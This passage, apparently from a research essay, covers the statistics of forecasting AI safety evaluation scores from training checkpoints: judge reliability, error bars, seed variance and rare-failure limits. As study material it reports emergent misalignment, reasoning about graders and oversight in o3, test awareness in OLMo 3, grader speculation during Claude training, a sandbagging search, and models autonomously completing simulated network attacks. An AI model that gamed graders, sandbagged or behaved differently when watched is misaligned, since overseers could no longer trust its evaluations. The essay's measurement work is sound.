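Emergent misalignment is hard to forecast from early checkpoints because it appears after models have learned most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every few steps of a 40-step fine-tuning run. At the last checkpoint before significant misalignment appeared, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point at step 8 with both seeds, but the timing differed between seeds in another model. An evaluator who stopped testing DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 would have seen a flat alignment score in a model that had almost learned the task, and extrapolating that score would have missed the later misalignment.

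#### Predictions from the model before fine-tuning

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues) tests whether a model's state before fine-tuning can predict which questions it will give misaligned answers to afterwards. The researchers fed each test question to the original model and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They then fitted a regression that predicts the alignment score on each question after fine-tuning from the squared projections of these activations on 150 random directions. On questions left out of the fit, the regression accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions.

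If R² is 50%, the regression's typical error on a question's score is 71% as large as the error from predicting the average for every question, and if R² is 20%, it is 89% as large. Fitting the regression also requires scores from a fine-tuned model, so a team could use it before any fine-tuning only by carrying over the fit from an earlier run, which the researchers did not test. The regression ranks questions within one fine-tuned model and does not predict the overall level of misalignment in a new run.

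Training loss gave a better indication of the overall level of misalignment. When Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule on one set of risky financial advice, runs with lower loss were more misaligned. Loss and alignment score had a correlation of about 0.84 across runs on the largest set of harmful questions. A team could therefore monitor loss alongside the misalignment score. This result comes from one model and one dataset, and the runs differed in schedule, so it does not show how closely loss would track differences between seeds.

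### How the choice of questions changes the rate

The misalignment rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study reported a rate of about 20% on eight questions its researchers had chosen because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

A small set of questions also exaggerates differences between runs. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the run with lower training loss was nevertheless better aligned, and recorded the largest difference in score. It was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the usual 24-question test, but only about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more questions. They sampled 100 answers to each of the 24 questions, so randomness in the answers cannot explain much of the larger gap. More likely, each run does better on some questions and worse on others, and these differences average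 out only over many questions.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual eight-question test with a 3,202-item test that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The study ran both tests on 104 models, made by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets. The rate from the eight-question test tracked the average shift across behaviours well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at identifying which behaviours had changed.

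Each shift is measured as a share of the room left for a behaviour to get worse, so a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, the behaviour on which a pair differed most had a median difference of 0.28. Drawing different test items for the same model produced a difference of only 0.07. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, even though their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. A forecaster who tracked only the rate on the eight questions could correctly predict that it would stay near zero and miss the shift in discrimination.

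Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each model on each dataset with only one seed, so their intervals reflect only the test items. In their ranking, Qwen3-8B scores 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B scores 0.220. If the seed moved each result by a standard deviation of 0.04, averaging over 13 datasets would reduce that to 0.011 per model. The difference between two models would then have a standard deviation of about 0.016, the same as the observed gap, so another set of seeds could easily reverse the order.

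### Graders and thresholds

Two judge models can agree on most answers and still produce very different compliance rates. When Larsen had a Llama model and a Claude model label the same 35,005 answers, they agreed on 89.1%, but the Llama judge labelled 5.6% of answers as full compliance and the Claude judge labelled 8.3%. The disagreements mostly went one way. The Llama judge labelled 940 answers as refusals that the Claude judge labelled as full compliance, and the reverse happened only six times.

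The Claude judge also labelled identical answers inconsistently. At temperature zero, one model answered 154 requests exactly the same way with all five seeds, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests.

Comparing a judge with people makes it possible to work out how its errors affect a trend. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies misalignment caused by harmful examples in a prompt, without any fine-tuning. On 320 answers that people had labelled, the judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 98.9% of the others (its specificity). The rate it reports is

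judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With these values, the judge overstates very low rates and understates high ones. A true rate of 1% appears as 1.9%, and a true rate of 40% appears as 34.7%. But because the judged rate always increases with the true rate, a real rise still appears as a rise, provided the judge's accuracy stays the same throughout training.

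The cut-off for calling an answer misaligned has a similar effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that moving the cut-off from 50 to 90 changed the rates but did not change the pattern before and after fine-tuning for any of four models on three tasks. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a larger check, which reclassified 509,453 scored answers with five cut-offs from 20 to 40. The direction of the change agreed in more than 96% of cases at every cut-off.

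The changes in these checks were large enough to show up with a different cut-off, but a subtler change might not. Suppose that before further training, 90 answers in 100 score 90, five score 45 and five score 10. Afterwards, 70 score 90, 25 score 45 and five score 10. With a cut-off of 30, the misalignment rate is 5% both times. With a cut-off of 50, it rises from 10% to 30%. The training examined in the consistency study reduced severe misalignment (scores below 20) less than milder forms, which gives some reason to expect such cases. A forecaster can avoid the problem by recording the raw scores at every checkpoint.

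Changing the judge can alter a conclusion when the effect is small. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), three judges scored the same answers from models with emergent misalignment. Two newer judges gave scores that correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.95. When the cut-off for misalignment was applied, one agreed with GPT-4o almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.90) and the other less well (0.76), because it classed fewer answers as misaligned. Two training methods counted as equivalent under two of the judges but differed by a statistically significant 0.6 points under the third.

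Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a case in which a judge's accuracy changed during training and produced a false trend. They fine-tuned models on science and reading tests that require a single letter or word as the answer, and the models then often answered harmful requests in the same format. Llama Guard, the safety classifier used as the judge, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a lone letter gives no help to someone with a harmful aim. Measured harmfulness rose as the models' answers became less coherent.

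Running more seeds would not expose this error, because every run learns the same format and the judge makes the same mistake each time. The harmfulness curve would look repeatable in direction and level. To detect the error, a team could have people grade a sample of answers from an early and a late checkpoint, then check that the judge is about equally accurate on both.

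## Error bars for a forecast from a single run

In April and May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was among the most capable at the time. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The first checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A newer checkpoint completed the attack in six of ten attempts (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

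### Three successes in ten against six in ten

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this difference. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, their nine successes would be spread at random over the two sets of ten attempts. A split at least as uneven as three against six would occur 37% of the time (p = 0.37), so these 20 attempts alone do not show that the model changed.

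A p-value of 0.37 does not show that the checkpoints were equal either. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that Fisher's test is overly cautious with small samples, and recommends a Bayesian calculation that treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n attempts, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, which is Beta(4, 8) for the first checkpoint and Beta(7, 5) for the newer one. The probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is 90%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points worse to about 60 points better.

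AISI has a second network exercise, Cooling Tower, which the first checkpoint never completed and the newer one completed in three of ten attempts. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, an exact test combining both exercises gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger April version. Some observers had judged Mythos Preview to be no better than a rival model, GPT-5.5, based on scores from the early version. Their measurements were accurate, but they were unknowingly using one checkpoint to predict another.

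An evaluator would need roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, so running that many would be expensive.

Even with 40 attempts, the results would apply only to these two checkpoints. For another set of cyber tests, AISI calculates error bands by resampling the tasks and the attempts 1,000 times. Like the Multi-Bootstrap with a single seed, this method does not account for differences between training runs.

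### Trends inside single training runs

Developers have also described behaviour that changed during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied how often a model reasons about grading or oversight when the task does not mention them. OpenAI reports that this reasoning increased in safety tests, ability tests and games over part of the reinforcement learning of its o3 model and newer ones. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.

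A forecaster who extended that rise to the released o3 would probably have predicted too much of the behaviour. In a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noted that the released o3 scored lower than two checkpoints from its reinforcement learning. The drop probably came from OpenAI's safety training, all of which followed the measured rise.

A similar rise occurred in an open model with a different recipe. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The version with more training remarked about twice as often that it might be in a test. Since two developers saw an increase, there is some evidence that this kind of training tends to cause one. But neither comparison includes a second seed, so we can't tell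 how large the increase would be in a rerun of either recipe. With enough prompts, a team can establish that a score rose in one run, but a rerun could still show half the rise or twice as much.

In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a behaviour that seemed to fade during training. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The most striking cases, in which nothing had told the model that it was being graded, came from relatively early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear cases of that open reasoning in the final model. Another Anthropic model, asked to review a draft of the card, recommended confirming that a claim about late training was based on a check of the released checkpoint across the relevant kinds of task. A forecast may likewise not hold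 for the released model if the last checkpoint tested was a different one.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a safety team tests five checkpoints of one run on 500 prompts each and records how often the model gives a harmful answer. All the numbers are invented:

| Share of training completed | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (%) | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Binomial standard error (points) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

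The straight line that fits these scores best passes through their average, 7.2%, at 70% of training. It rises by 0.15 points for each further 1% of training, so the forecast for the end is

7.2 + 0.15 × 30 = 11.7%

The rise within this run is well established. The slope is about four times its standard error, although no two neighbouring scores differ by more than chance could explain. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference of δ between two models:

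n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference on one prompt / δ²

The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 7% to 10%, the formula gives about 1,350 prompts if the checkpoints succeed and fail independently. If they answer the same prompts and their results correlate at 0.5, it gives about 690. The team's 500 prompts are too few to compare two checkpoints reliably, but the five tests together are enough to establish a trend.

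The uncertainty of the forecast depends on how much each score contributes to it. The fitted line's value at 100% is a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last checkpoint has the greatest influence, and the first two count negatively because a low early score makes the line steeper. The squared weights add up to 1.10. If every score has the standard error of the middle checkpoint, 1.14 points, the variance of the forecast is 1.10 × 1.14². The test of the finished model will have measurement noise of its own, which adds another 1.14²:

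same-run variance = 1.14² × (1.10 + 1) = 2.73

The square root is 1.65 points, and 1.96 times that is 3.2, so the 95% interval for the finished model's score is 8.5% to 14.9%. Using a separate standard error for each score, including a larger one for the final test, widens the interval to 7.9% to 15.5%.

This interval accounts only for measurement noise. If the model's true failure rate also varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the variance rises to 4.83 and the interval becomes 7.4% to 16.0%.

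For a new run, the team also has to allow for differences between runs. Suppose that runs of this recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points around their shared trend. That is close to the 3.4 points that Chang and colleagues found for refusals, though their models failed on about half the prompts by the same judge, and a rate near 10% may well vary less. The team must add this variance twice, once for each run's offset:

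new-run variance = 2.73 + 3² + 3² = 20.73

The standard error is now 4.55 points, and the interval runs from 2.8% to 20.6%.

If the team has decided not to release a model that scores above 15%, the chance of exceeding that limit is about 2% for the run it measured and 23% for a new run. A developer who tests a pilot run and then trains the real model from scratch needs the figure for a new run.

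### What could make the interval wrong

These figures depend most on the assumption that nothing new happens in the last tenth of training. A new stage of training, a different data mixture or an abrupt change in behaviour can move the score by more than the full width of the interval. The o3 checkpoints show how later safety training can change a score, and the branches that Lu and colleagues trained from one checkpoint differed by several points after 1% more pretraining.

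The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line would put the failure rate slightly below zero at 20% of training, which is impossible. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds of failure avoids this and gives a forecast of 13.2%. A curve that flattens, fitted to the logarithm of training time, gives 11.1%. All three fit the five scores to within measurement noise, so we cannot tell from the data which is right. The interval around the straight line does not include this uncertainty.

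Standard statistical software would report a much narrower interval, 10.2% to 13.2%, because it estimates the noise from the scores' distances to the fitted line, which are very small here. Independent binomial noise would produce a fit this close only about 3% of the time. The fit is more likely this close because all the checkpoints answered the same 500 prompts and so share part of their measurement noise. The narrow interval may be right for those 500 prompts, although a noise estimate from five points is unreliable. It is too narrow for harmful requests in general.

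Removing each checkpoint in turn and refitting the line keeps the forecast between 11.5% and 12.1%. If the team instead hides the last two scores and fits a line to the first three, the line predicts 10.2% at the 90% mark, where the observed score is 10%. These checks would reveal a forecast that depended on one stray score, but they cannot show that the trend will continue.

A fitted trend can change little when any single point is removed and still fail to predict the next one. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. Each point in that series is a different model rather than a checkpoint, but the same reasoning applies to checkpoint forecasts.

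The test conditions also have to stay the same across checkpoints. In the network exercise, Mythos Preview completed more steps on average as AISI let it use more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. If a team gave later checkpoints a higher token limit, some of the measured rise would come from the extra tokens. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. The judge model's accuracy also has to stay the same, since a shift during training can produce a trend by itself.

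### How many runs it takes to estimate the spread

The figure of 3 points for the spread between runs came from nowhere, as it would for most teams. A team that could afford a few runs would have an estimate, but a rough one. If scores follow a normal curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from

estimate × sqrt((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to estimate × sqrt((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where n is the number of runs and the two χ² values come from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The second column below gives the two multipliers, and the third applies them to an estimate of 3 points. The last column gives the 95% error in predicting one further run from the average of the n runs, allowing for the uncertainty of the estimate:

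| Number of runs | Multiples of the estimate | True standard deviation if the estimate is 3 points | Error in predicting the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 | 1.3 to 96 | ±47 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 1.6 to 19 | ±15 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 1.8 to 8.6 | ±9.1 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 2.1 to 5.5 | ±7.1 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 2.3 to 4.4 | ±6.4 |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.5 to 3.7 | ±6.1 |

With two runs, the team learns almost nothing about the spread. With three, the number researchers can often manage, the highest plausible value for the spread is still about 12 times the lowest. The largest improvement comes between two runs and five. Beyond ten, more runs improve the prediction little, because most of the remaining error comes from the natural variation of the next run, which earlier data cannot remove.

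The table counts finished runs and does not account for measurement noise. It also assumes a normal distribution, so it does not hold for recipes that produce occasional outlier runs or two distinct groups of runs.

### When a test finds no failures

Many of the behaviours that worry safety teams are rare, and a test may find none. The usual formula then gives a standard error of sqrt(0 × 1/n), or zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Resampling the questions with the ordinary bootstrap was also unreliable. If a model succeeds on all 500 questions, for example, every resample also contains 500 successes, so the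 interval has zero width.

A simple argument gives a better answer. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large n the solution is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a checkpoint shows no failures in 500 prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million similar conversations. The Bayesian method gives almost the same limit. The Wilson interval, another formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, puts the limit slightly higher, at about 0.8%, because it allows for error in both directions.

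Anthropic described grader speculation that occurred in about one training episode in 1,000. A test of 500 prompts would miss a behaviour that rare 61% of the time, and a team would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic found it by reviewing several hundred thousand training transcripts.

The rule needs independent prompts and a reliable judge. If the 500 prompts were ten rewordings of each of 50 requests, and the model responded the same way to all ten, the limit would be about 6%. A judge that catches only 85% of failures raises the limit from 0.6% to 0.7%, if it misses them at random. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, the rule gives no limit on how often that kind occurs.

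Mixing checkpoints in one sample also weakens the conclusion about each checkpoint. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of a search for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from four versions of Claude Opus 4.6 (two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a version trained only to be helpful) and found no explicit cases. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate in the whole sample. If each version contributed 250 transcripts, the limit for any one of them is 1.2%. Both limits cover only sandbagging that a grading model could detect, because researchers read only the transcripts it flagged.

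Checkpoints with no observed failures are a poor basis for extrapolation. A line fitted to five such results predicts zero failures at the end of training, but the same results are likely even if the true failure rate climbs from 0.01% to 0.1%. The forecaster can report an upper limit on the failure rate at each checkpoint, but cannot tell whether the rate is rising.

### What to do without a second full run

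Testing more prompts takes the fewest resources. With 5,000 prompts per checkpoint instead of 500, the interval for the measured run in the worked example shrinks from ±3.2 points to ±1.0. For a new run, it shrinks only from ±8.9 to ±8.4, because nearly all the variance comes from differences between runs. Where good prompts are hard to write, sampling more answers to each one partly replaces adding prompts. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers instead of one reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

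Adding more prompts of the same kind to a test cannot reveal failures that the test was not designed to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, so even a precise forecast of its scores on those tests would not have predicted the failures. OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards.

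Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise, which extra prompts do not affect, but leaves the run's offset untouched.

Training several small models with different seeds is the way to observe differences between runs directly that takes the least compute. Ten one-billion-parameter models like those of Chang and colleagues would take about 7,500 GPU-hours. These runs show which tests vary most between seeds, give a first estimate of the spread, and may include an outlier. They don't show whether the spread is the same in a model hundreds of times larger. Some behaviours, such as deception over a long task, may not appear in small models at all, and the small runs provide no estimate for those.

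Developers already use smaller training runs to judge risk, though not necessarily with repeated seeds. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it assessed the model's behaviour with smaller-scale training and evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the decision to a security incident and to early evidence of advanced hacking ability in an upcoming model. A single small run can show that a recipe may produce a behaviour. If the behaviour does not appear, the team cannot tell whether the recipe is safe, the model was too small or the seed happened not to produce it.

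The last option is to repeat only the end of training. A team can copy the checkpoint at 80% of training and finish the run several times, changing only the order of the remaining data. Each branch uses a fifth of the compute of a full run, so four extra branches use less than one full repeat. Repeating only post-training uses even less.

The spread among the branches directly measures how much chance can still change the result from that point on, which is what a same-run forecast needs. It also includes measurement noise, so the team should subtract the binomial variance before using it. If four branches and the original run end at 10%, 11%, 12%, 12% and 14%, their standard deviation is 1.5 points, and noise from 500 prompts alone would produce about 1.4. The results would then show no sign of another source of variation, though five runs are too few to rule one out.

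All the branches share the first 80% of training, so they also share any offset that arose during it. Summers and Dinneen found that image classifiers varied less when randomness entered later in training, so the branches will probably differ less than independent runs would. A team should therefore treat the spread among branches as a minimum for the error bar on a forecast for a new run. The refusal study is consistent with this, since a new post-training seed changed the average rate less than a new pretraining run did.

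If none of these is possible, the team can still calculate how much its conclusion depends on the missing number. The table repeats the worked forecast for a new run with three assumed values of the spread:

| Assumed standard deviation between runs | 95% interval for a new run | Chance of scoring above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7.4% to 16.0% | 6% |
| 3 points | 2.8% to 20.6% | 23% |
| 6 points | 0% to 28.6% | 35% |

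The normal curve gives a negative lower bound in the last row, so the table shows zero instead. Considering only ordinary variation between runs, a team that would accept a 35% chance of exceeding its limit can proceed without knowing the spread. A team that would accept 10% but not 20% needs to know whether the spread is closer to 1 point or 3, which it cannot estimate from a single run.
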